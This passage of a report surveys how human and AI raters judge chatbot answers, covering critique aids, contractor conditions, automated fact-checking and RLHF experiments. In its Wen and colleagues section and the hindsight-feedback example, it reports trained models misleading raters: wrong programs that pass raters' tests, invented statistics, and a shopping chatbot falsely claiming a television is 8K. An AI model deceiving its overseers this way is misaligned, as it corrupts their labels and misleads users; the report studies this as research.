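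That vigilance may fade. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found that annotators at first questioned a model's labels but grew more comfortable with them over time. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) raised the same concern about student annotators, since consistently good suggestions may build trust and lead people to accept more of the model's errors. For this reason, a developer might reasonably forbid raters to consult their own chatbots.

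### Evidence without a verdict

If raters defer to a model's verdict, a developer can try hiding the verdict from them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with labels from high-quality human raters.

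The researchers also built an AI rater that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed with it. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted human raters.

People were more accurate than the AI rater on the sentences it was unsure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the AI verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

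The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI rater's work on these difficult sentences. Showing only search results and selected quotations raised the average accuracy of individual raters to 73.3%, significantly above that of unassisted raters. No other form of help produced a significant improvement, including one that showed raters two opposing arguments. The figures below, for individual raters, help to explain why:

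| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. This weakens the argument that giving reasons protects raters from deferring to the AI. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a model can find a useful page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

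Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with search results and quotations, and used the majority verdict for the difficult sentences. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, higher than either the AI rater or people achieved alone. This is the clearest case in these studies of assistance beating both, although the result also depended on sending people the right sentences.

Practice may explain part of the final gain, from 89.3% to 91.3%. The lower figure came from the first round, and many of the later raters could have taken part before. In another round with more practiced raters, the accuracy of unassisted individuals on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sending people the difficult sentences still helped, with overall accuracy at 90.3%, but quotations no longer added a significant benefit. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and the model's confidence, made them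 less accurate than giving them no help.

### Shared blind spots

A critic may also miss errors that it shares with the model it criticizes. If both were trained on text that wrongly describes a drug as safe in pregnancy, the critic will probably not flag that claim in the model's answer. The risk is greatest when one model writes both the answers and the critiques, as in Saunders and colleagues' experiments.

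They reply that recognizing an error is often easier than avoiding it. A model may get a sum wrong and still find the wrong digit when it checks the result. In their tests on summaries, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but the models' ability to criticize those answers improved even faster. This reply applies better to careless errors than to false beliefs, since rereading a sentence won't correct a fact that the model learned wrongly.

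In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much human and model errors overlap. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a statement was true, whether a model was being deceptive, and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They compared the majority answers of groups of three people with answers from Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

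The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they fall on the same questions. The correlation between people's and models' errors was 0.41. So a human rater is more likely than a second model to catch a model's mistake, provided the rater doesn't adopt the model's view.

In this study, many did. The researchers tried two kinds of help. One showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet with short justifications. The other used Gemini to split the question into smaller ones and fill in the answers it was confident about. These are not critiques, but they test the same risk:

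| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when Sonnet was wrong (Sonnet's possible answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Correct when Gemini was wrong (Gemini's smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Correct on all questions, with Sonnet's possible answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct on all questions, with Gemini's smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The overall figures barely changed because raters with help did better on questions the model got right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that people were correcting far fewer of the model's errors.

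Gemini alone was right about 63.4% of the time. People with its help beat both Gemini and unassisted people, but only by a point or two. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, higher than people with its help. The results varied a lot by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. Sonnet had no web search when it was helping raters, which may partly explain the drop. The researchers caution that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused these differences.

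When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list of suggestions was right, raters who picked from the list did worse than chance. Only 11% picked the right answer on a set of questions about deception, and 16% on a set about values, while choosing at random from three answers would give 33%. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may simply have looked more convincing to them. Showing raters alternatives therefore doesn't guarantee that they will recognize the right one.

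### Untested effects on training

McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on labels from raters who had used CriticGPT. They assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, the resulting labels will produce a better model. They note that this might be false because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

Suppose a model often writes critiques that fault programs for not handling unusual inputs, even when the programs are short scripts that will never receive any. Raters who see these critiques may all mark down the simpler program, and their labels would then favor unnecessary code. An unassisted rater might miss more bugs but wouldn't have this bias.

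OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to integrate critics like CriticGPT into its labeling process. A developer could test whether critiques improve the finished model by having raters label the same pairs of programs with and without them, training one model on each set of labels, and running both models' programs against thorough tests. McAleese and colleagues describe a similar comparison as the ideal evaluation but say they didn't run it because of the cost.

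## Who does the rating: contractors, experts and AI raters

A critique or a search engine helps only raters who can use it. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT had years of programming experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Many other raters get a few minutes per answer, often on subjects they have never studied, and some lose their jobs if they consult an AI model.

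### Three minutes per answer

Google released its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in 2023. Thousands of contractors rated Bard's answers through outsourcing companies such as Appen and Accenture. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes their working conditions, using internal documents and interviews with contractors. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, and deadlines for auditing an answer could be as short as three minutes. Workers with no relevant expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws.

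Google's guidelines asked raters to make sure that responses contained no inaccurate or misleading information. But raters were to judge this from their "current knowledge or quick web search" and did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness.

One example in the guidelines was an answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed this as a minor error in context, which deliberately lowers the error weight, w, much like the exception in InstructGPT's instructions. That is defensible for such a broad question. Alex Hanna, a former AI ethicist at Google, told Alba that the error was still troubling, because errors like this make a chatbot's details look correct when they aren't.

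A rater has to find an error before deciding that it is minor, and three minutes is very little time for that. Niwa and colleagues' annotators took about three minutes to check one claim, and responses in their dataset averaged about 11 claims. Suppose a pair of responses contains 22 claims, one of them false, and a rater checks claims in random order at that speed. The rater always recognizes the false claim on reaching it, and lets it decide the label. With style luck, s, at 0.5, the detection rate, d, and label accuracy, A, would be:

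| Time for the pair | Claims checked | d | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 | 5% | 0.52 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 50 minutes | 16 | 73% | 0.86 |
| 66 minutes | 22 | 100% | 1.00 |

Real raters would do better than the first row, because they can start with the most doubtful claim and may spot some errors from memory. But when a rater has only three minutes, the label depends mostly on what they already know. At $14 an hour, the rater's time costs 70 cents in the first row and $15.40 in the last, which partly explains the deadlines.

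Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned Congress in May 2023 that the speed required of raters could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews.

Raters could also ask Google what an instruction meant only through a comment field on each task. Stiennon and colleagues had answered their raters' questions in a shared chat room, which is much easier with a small group than with thousands of people employed by other companies.

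### Prompts outside a rater's field

In December 2024, Google changed a rule for contractors who rated Gemini through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. TechCrunch, which saw the internal guidance, first reported the change. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors were previously supposed to skip tasks if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or math. The new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field.

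Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that contractors could now skip a task only if something essential was missing, such as the full prompt or response, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. A contractor with no scientific background could no longer skip a specialized question about cardiology. One contractor objected that skipping was surely meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

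Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

This could work if Google used the notes to separate the two kinds of judgment, so that it could keep a contractor's opinion of the formatting and ignore the same contractor's opinion of the cardiology. But this is hard with a single overall rating. A rater who doesn't know the daily limit for acetaminophen can still judge the tone, the layout and the advice about cold remedies, and the thorough answer with the wrong limit is better on all three.

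The word "directly" also leaves open the possibility that the ratings help train Gemini, since preference labels normally train a reward model and so affect the chatbot only indirectly. Even if Google used the ratings purely for measurement, raters who overlook errors could make a less accurate version of Gemini look like an improvement. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether a response is supported by a given text and so wouldn't catch an error in the text itself.

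The rule has some merit. If every rater skips cardiology, the developer gets no labels on it, and even a non-expert can tell when an answer rambles or ignores half the question. It is probably best to have non-experts check for those problems and a doctor rate the medical content.

OpenAI seems to have split up the work in a similar way. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to describe a project in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarize what the user wanted, then critique several versions of the response and rate them from 1 to 7, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. They look for faults such as flattery and too many emojis. They flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which suggests that someone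 else grades it.

These raters reportedly earn over $50 an hour, so low pay doesn't explain why they don't check facts. Judging only style is a reasonable task, but each rating applies to the whole response. If a developer trains on these ratings without a separate rating for correctness, the training also rewards any false claims in responses preferred for their tone.

### What experts add

Companies have been moving toward better-qualified raters. Scale AI began with large numbers of contractors who labeled text and images, and gradually enlisted better-paid people with doctorates or nursing degrees, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reports that OpenAI decided to phase out its work with Scale and was turning to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which specializes in finding experts. In 2023, Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, and GlobalLogic eventually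 hired as many as 2,000 of them, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which recounts reporting by WIRED.

A rough estimate from Wu and Aji's ratings is that an expert would choose a correct answer over an equally long one with major errors about 83% of the time, and a crowd-worker about 59%. The two kinds of answer were similar in style, so s should be close to 0.5. That makes dw, the chance that the rater finds an error and lets it decide the label, about 0.65 for experts and 0.19 for crowd-workers.

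This large difference has little to do with specialist knowledge, because the questions needed none. The experts probably read more carefully or were more used to reading for accuracy. Choosing careful raters and giving them enough time may therefore provide some of the benefit of hiring experts at lower cost.

Expertise is also not enough by itself, as the Python programmers who misjudged about half of the incorrect assertions showed.

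An expert also has to get the right prompts. Suppose prompts are spread evenly over ten fields, and a team has one expert in each. An expert finds 70% of errors in their own field and 20% in the others, which is also the rate for a non-expert in any field. With w at 1 and s at 0.5:

| Who rates the prompt | d | A |
|---|---|---|
| A non-expert | 20% | 0.60 |
| An expert, assigned at random | 25% | 0.63 |
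| The expert in that field | 70% | 0.85 |

A company that hires experts but assigns prompts at random gets almost no benefit from their expertise. Letting raters skip prompts is a crude way to match them with suitable ones, provided that someone else rates the skipped prompts. This is why the Gemini contractor's objection about passing tasks to someone better qualified was a good one.

Experts are also expensive. A budget of $2.50 per label pays for three minutes of work from someone who earns $50 an hour, or almost 11 minutes from someone who earns $14. For a fact that anyone can look up, such as the year a film came out, the cheaper rater with more time may produce the better label. The expert is more useful for questions that a search doesn't settle, such as whether a tax exemption applies to an unusual kind of trust.

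Experience seems to help too, since Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters were more accurate in the round with more experienced people. High turnover among raters wastes this experience. Goreja reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI projects lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Many believed they were dismissed for complaining about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

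Raters are also less likely to point out a bad instruction if they think complaining could get them fired. Six Appen raters who worked on Google products were fired in June 2023 and alleged it was for organizing, though they got their jobs back the same month. Fortune (2025) reported in February that a later complaint accused GlobalLogic of firing a task lead, Ricardo Levario, for raising pay issues. These are allegations, and none shows an effect on labels. But Google's contractors were in a good position to notice that three minutes was too short, and they had few safe ways to say so.

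### Contractors who use chatbots

Raters who lack time or knowledge may be tempted to ask a chatbot, which OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to do. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two said that people had been fired or removed from projects for using AI, and one said that colleagues used it "all the time". Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

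Under the ban, the contractors who review other people's work may not use even the writing assistant Grammarly or AI translation. Some of InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, had used a translation service.

404 Media, which published the story, connects the ban to "model collapse", in which models get worse when developers train them on AI-generated text. This worry is reasonable for the comments and critiques that contractors write, but it applies less clearly to a preference label, which is only a choice between responses. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* points out that the reporting doesn't prove that OpenAI's models have suffered model collapse.

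The better argument for using human judgment in preference labels is that it is independent of the model's. Suppose three raters each pick the correct response 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. Now suppose two of them copy a chatbot that is also right 80% of the time. The majority verdict is always the chatbot's, so accuracy falls to 80%, whatever the third rater does. The developer sees more agreement and may conclude that the labels have improved.

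Developers can get a chatbot's opinion far more cheaply by asking the chatbot directly. They pay people partly to catch mistakes that models share. Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's errors.

The ban on using AI is hard to enforce. The internal guidance forbids AI detection software, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished very quickly. They are told to judge the overall pattern and not to tell contractors which signs they noticed, since that would help contractors hide their use of AI. Most of these signs appear in written comments, so the ban is probably weakest for the labels themselves, because a rater can copy a chatbot's choice without writing anything. Reviewers could also wrongly flag honest contractors who write in a similar style or work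 fast.

The ban is awkward for OpenAI, which built CriticGPT and said in 2024 that it was beginning to give raters critiques written by models like it. Even if such critiques help raters find errors, one possible reason to dismiss contractors who seek their own is that OpenAI can control the aid it provides. It can record which raters saw which critique, compare their labels with those of raters who saw none, and adjust how many false alarms the critic raises. It can also leave out the verdict, which Jain and colleagues found was the part that misled people. When a contractor privately asks a chatbot, the developer doesn't know what the chatbot said, or that it was used at all, and treats the result as an independent human label.

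That is a good reason to forbid secret use of AI, but a contractor who doesn't understand a response and has no approved aid must guess or judge by appearance. A developer could reduce the temptation to use AI secretly by supplying a search tool that shows quotations without a verdict, and by allowing enough time to read them. Cox quotes a dismissed contractor who said they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work, so tedium may matter as much as difficulty.

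One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told 404 Media that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If labels are otherwise 80% accurate and a tenth of raters choose at random, accuracy falls to 77%. If those raters instead reverse their honest labels, it falls to 74%. Better guidelines and tools don't improve these raters' labels, though a developer could catch them by mixing in pairs with known answers.

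### How an AI rater checks facts

Some of Google's raters feared that they were training their own replacements. According to Goreja, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train an AI system that could do the rating. An AI rater that learns to imitate hurried raters will also learn their mistakes. But it can use tools, and boredom won't make it careless when there are many claims to check.

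The best-known method for this is SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It judges a long response one claim at a time. One of Findeis and colleagues' test pairs consists of two descriptions of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which has eight stories. One of them includes the phrase "The final design included nine stories". SAFE would handle it in four steps:

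1. A language model splits the response into individual claims, including the one about the stories.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "The final design" becomes "the final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa".
3. The model drops claims that aren't relevant to the question.
4. For each remaining claim, the model searches the web, reads the results and decides whether they support it.

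The second step matters because a search for "the final design included nine stories" could return pages about any building. The fourth step judges whether search results support a claim, so SAFE can make the same mistake GopherCite's raters made when they accepted that Red Bull gives you wings.

Wei and colleagues found that SAFE sometimes outperformed non-expert crowd-workers. This is encouraging for AI raters, but crowd-workers are a low standard. They may have made mistakes because they were rushed or inattentive, and a developer can't tell from this comparison whether SAFE can replace a specialist.

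SAFE evaluates one response and doesn't produce a preference label. Findeis and colleagues built a system that produces preference labels using a version of SAFE, with up to three searches per claim by default. They left out the relevance step because they thought any false claim might matter when comparing two responses. They also added two tools that run code, one to check programs and one to check math.

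The system first prompts a language model with questions about each response, such as whether it contains math that would benefit from checking. It then runs the suitable tools on both responses. Finally, a model chooses the better response based on the question, the responses and all the tool results. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary AI rater instead.

### Web search and planted errors

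The researchers tested fact-checking on their 100 pairs with planted errors. Human annotators were 76.83% accurate excluding ties, or 72% accurate if each tie counts as half a correct choice.

The researchers tried two prompts with GPT-4o. The simple one just asked which text was better. The detailed one, from an evaluation method called ArenaHard, gave fuller instructions and had the model write its own answer to the question first. They used similar raters for code and math. The table shows how often each rater chose the correct response:

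| Task | AI rater | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted factual errors | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Planted factual errors | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Math problems (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
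| Math problems (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On factual errors, the detailed prompt alone raised accuracy by 15 points, almost as much as web search did. Once GPT-4o had the detailed prompt, search added only two points. A developer who tested search only with the simple prompt would greatly overestimate its value. The detailed prompt may work partly because the model writes its own answer first and can compare the responses with it. The prompt may also make the model give more weight to facts and less to style, which would raise w.

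Running code made the biggest difference. The programming test used 310 competition problems. Without tools, the AI raters usually preferred GPT-4's failed attempt to the correct program. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right only 31% of the time, so its s was at most 0.31. If s stayed the same when it got the tool, its 71% accuracy means dw was at least 0.58. The tool found errors often enough to outweigh a strong bias toward the wrong program.

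The researchers didn't give the AI raters a test suite for these problems. The tool, OpenAI's code interpreter, could write its own tests and run the program several times before reporting a conclusion, much as a human rater with a sandbox would have to do. It still chose the wrong program more than a quarter of the time. Its gains were larger than those from showing execution results to BigCodeArena's AI raters, whose task was to match human votes.

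The math results were mixed. Tools helped on RewardMATH, but the researchers also tried 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, pairing its wrong answer with the correct one. On these, raters with tools got only around 56% right, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than all of them. The word problems were unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge because they were selected from its own mistakes. A model that misreads a word problem may well write code that repeats the misreading, and the code will confirm the wrong answer. RewardMATH's problems were not selected this way, which may explain the difference.

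On simple programming tasks, tools lowered the raters' accuracy by up to nine points. GPT-4-style raters were already right more than 97% of the time, so the tools could correct almost no errors and could easily introduce new ones. On general chat and safety questions, accuracy fell by less than two points, largely because the system used no tools on 73.9% of the pairs.

The researchers also examined 30 pairs from these general questions where the system used a tool and still chose wrongly. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For instance, when a user asked for something dangerous, it sometimes fact-checked both responses and preferred the more accurate one when it should have preferred the refusal. In 18 cases, some of them among those nine, the AI rater was wrong with or without tools.

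Giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the researchers' step-by-step procedure didn't noticeably improve its accuracy as a rater on any of the four datasets they tried. Search Arena's voters, who had links but no instructions to check them, may have had a similar problem. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the detailed prompt, it often ignored the required format, so they couldn't extract a label.

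### What planted errors leave out

Planted errors are useful because the researchers know exactly where they are, but wrong names, numbers and dates are also the easiest errors to check. A rater can look up how many stories the Leaning Tower has on one page, but no single page is enough to judge whether an answer about a medical treatment leaves out its main risk, or whether a summary of a war gives too much weight to one cause.

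The way researchers plant errors also makes them easier for a model to detect. GPT-4o mini wrote the original responses and the researchers then changed some of the facts, so the false version often contradicted something that a closely related model had got right. GPT-4o could presumably catch many of these errors from memory, which would explain how it reached 78% without searching. In real labeling, the model makes the errors itself, and an AI rater with similar training may share them, so search could help more than the two-point gain suggests.

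Findeis and colleagues also tried to keep the two responses alike in style. This lets the test measure fact-checking separately from style, but it can't show whether an AI rater would still penalize a wrong date if it appeared in the more polished response.

Niwa and colleagues' 2026 Japanese test set partly fills the gap, because its claims came from real chatbot responses and its errors weren't planted. The AI models they tested scored lower when they had to find the deciding passage themselves, so AI raters still seem to have trouble finding that passage, which search is supposed to make easy.

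## What training on the labels does to their accuracy

Planted errors stay the same however many raters look for them, but a policy's own errors change during training because the reward penalizes only the ones raters tend to catch. Label accuracy measured on a model's responses before training may therefore no longer hold afterward.

### Errors that survive training

Suppose the reward model gives correct responses 1.4 extra points and bases the rest of the score on style. Training makes high-scoring responses more common. A correct response can score 3 with 1.6 points for style, but an incorrect one needs 3 points for style. Among responses with the same high score, the incorrect ones therefore have 1.4 more points for style. If a rater compares a correct and an incorrect response with the same score and finds no error, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct one a 20% chance of being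 preferred.

Style luck, s, has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 if correct and incorrect responses were equally polished at the start. The table shows the effect on label accuracy, A, when raters always base the label on an error they find (w = 1). In the last column, the detection rate, d, has also fallen by 0.2.

| | Before training | s falls to 0.2 | s falls to 0.2 and d falls by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
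| No aid (d = 0.4 at first) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| With an aid (d = 0.8 at first) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Raters fall back on style only when they find no error, which happens in 60% of pairs without the aid and 20% with it. The same drop in s therefore lowers label accuracy by 18 points without the aid and by 6 points with it. If d doesn't change, the aid raises accuracy by 20 points before training and by 32 points afterward.

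But d may well fall too. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Raters catch 80% of the errors in one half, such as contradictions within a response, and 10% of those in the other half, such as wrong drug limits, so d is 0.45. If training removes 90% of the first kind and none of the second, 55 errors remain and d falls to 0.16.

The model in this example has improved, since raters now miss 46 errors instead of 55. A lower detection rate can simply mean that the easy errors are gone. But it is a bad sign if training has replaced them with hidden ones. With 5 easy errors and 95 hidden ones, raters would miss about 87. A developer can't tell these two cases apart from the labels alone, because raters complain less in both.

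Collecting new labels on the trained policy's responses helps only if raters can find the errors the policy now makes. In the worst cell of the table, where A is 0.36, new labels would favor the incorrect response in almost two-thirds of pairs.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes errors harder for real raters to find. It used two tasks with ground truth. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and three to five people with no time limit had established each correct answer. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

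The researchers first trained a small model for each task to imitate good answers. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- for reading questions, a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments
- for the same questions, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena
- for programming, a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 if it didn't

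The programming reward was a stand-in for raters. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). The correlation between raters' verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning, with the passage on the screen and three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write tests and run the code. The researchers had trained these raters, dropped candidates who did badly, and paid more for correct verdicts. Raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

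| Reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positives, before and after | Change in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 |

Raters approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

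Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This rules out one harmless explanation, that the trained model had stopped making mistakes on the easy questions and left raters with the hard ones. Raters weren't trying less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

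These raters judged one response at a time, so their results don't fit the formula for pairs exactly. If we treat every rejected wrong program as a detected error, the detection rate d fell from 0.70 to 0.52. With w at 1 and s at 0.5, A would fall from 0.85 to 0.76, and further if s fell too. The true detection rates were probably lower, because some of the rejections must have been guesses.

### How the wrong answers passed

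Training can produce wrong programs that get past a rater who runs the code. Wrong programs from the untrained version typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some from the trained version passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained version's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained version's program failed at least one of the rater's tests, though it passed 58.3% of the dataset's.

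The trained version's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, and the model had learned to pass tests of that kind.

On the reading questions, both versions invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, it chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access. The rater wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." GopherCite's word-for-word rule would have blocked an invented quotation, but it would not have stopped the model from quoting a real but misleading part of the passage, another tactic Wen and colleagues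 observed.

As a check, the researchers trained models with ground truth as the reward and had raters judge the answers to 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the harm came from the flaws in the rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. They describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

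The training code had cut each passage, usually a story, to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened passage, so the policy could do little better than guess on them.

The reward model had to score the policy's argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, without the story. In the formula, d was close to 0 and the reward could depend only on appearance. If a policy can't determine the answer and the judge can't check it, training mainly rewards persuasion.

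When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, it already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions. A model that always answers "B" will get about half of two-choice questions right, whatever its argument.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. In a further run, they kept the other changes but again gave the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story.

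| Run | Text for the policy | Text for the reward model | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Start of the story | None | About 52% before, 50% after |
| Rerun, full text | Whole story | Whole story | 49% before, 72% after |
| Rerun, text removed | Start of the story | None | Stayed near chance |

With the full story, true accuracy rose along with the reward, the opposite of the original result. In the last run, without the text, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the new model or the new prompts had already removed the decline. The paper's summary attributes the whole problem to the missing text, which this run doesn't fully support.

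The rerun also covered only one of the three settings and used no human raters, so we don't know whether people would have found the retrained model's wrong answers easier to spot. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but they think the original setup was unrealistic and probably inflated the effect.

The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, unreadable style that confused raters. But the reward came from running the programs, and raters could run them too, so the judging didn't rely only on reading them. The result isn't settled without a rerun, but it is the stronger half of the evidence.

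Zhang's finding that incomplete tests did little harm to a model's accuracy doesn't contradict it, because accuracy barely changed here too. The change was in how often people noticed the errors.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluation works that way in practice. This is a fair point about raters, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute and the raters in this study had three. But a rater with three minutes can still look up a quotation or a name, while a reward model without the story can't check anything. The original researchers also defended shortening the stories for the policy, saying that popular training software often cuts text off and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long passages. But even Llama 2 could read about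 8.5 times as much text as the code allowed.

### Evidence for the reward model

The two sides disagree about how realistic the experiment was, but their results are consistent on the effect of access to evidence. Training didn't make the answers more accurate when the judge had no text, but accuracy rose by 23 points when the judge and the policy both had it.

Giving raters access to the passage is not enough to make their labels accurate. The human raters had it and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, presumably because three minutes was too short to check them.

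The dispute also reveals a weakness in aids that only raters can use. Suppose a rater looks up the acetaminophen limit and prefers the correct answer, 4 grams. The reward model trains on this label, but its input is usually just the question and the two answers. It may learn the limit for this drug. For a drug that never came up in the labels, it must either have learned the limit elsewhere or rely on whatever features the preferred answers shared. Raters with a search tool might therefore find 80% of errors while the reward model trained on their labels finds far fewer, and the policy trains against the reward model.

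GopherCite avoided this gap by giving its reward model the same quotation that raters saw. A developer could likewise give the reward model the passages that raters record, or let it run its own searches. The rerun doesn't show how much this would help, because it gave the story to both the policy and the reward model. A run in which only the policy had the story would show how much of the 23-point gain depended on the reward model having it too.

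### Labels given after the outcome

Another way to expose errors is to ask for the label only after someone has acted on the response and seen the result. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with chatbots that advise shoppers.

In one example, a shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has the details of three sets, which the shopper can't see:

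| Option | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on labels given right after the conversation claimed that television B had 8K resolution and recommended it, while one trained on labels given after the purchase recommended television C. A shopper who can't see the product details has no reason to give the first answer a lower rating until the television arrives.

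Llama 3.1 70B stood in for human shoppers and raters. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, chose what to buy, and gave a preference between the stores' service. The procedure had three versions. With immediate feedback, the AI rater gave its preference straight after the conversations. With partial hindsight, it was first told whether the item it had bought met its requirement. With oracle hindsight, it was first told the full details. Each advice task had 11,000 comparisons.

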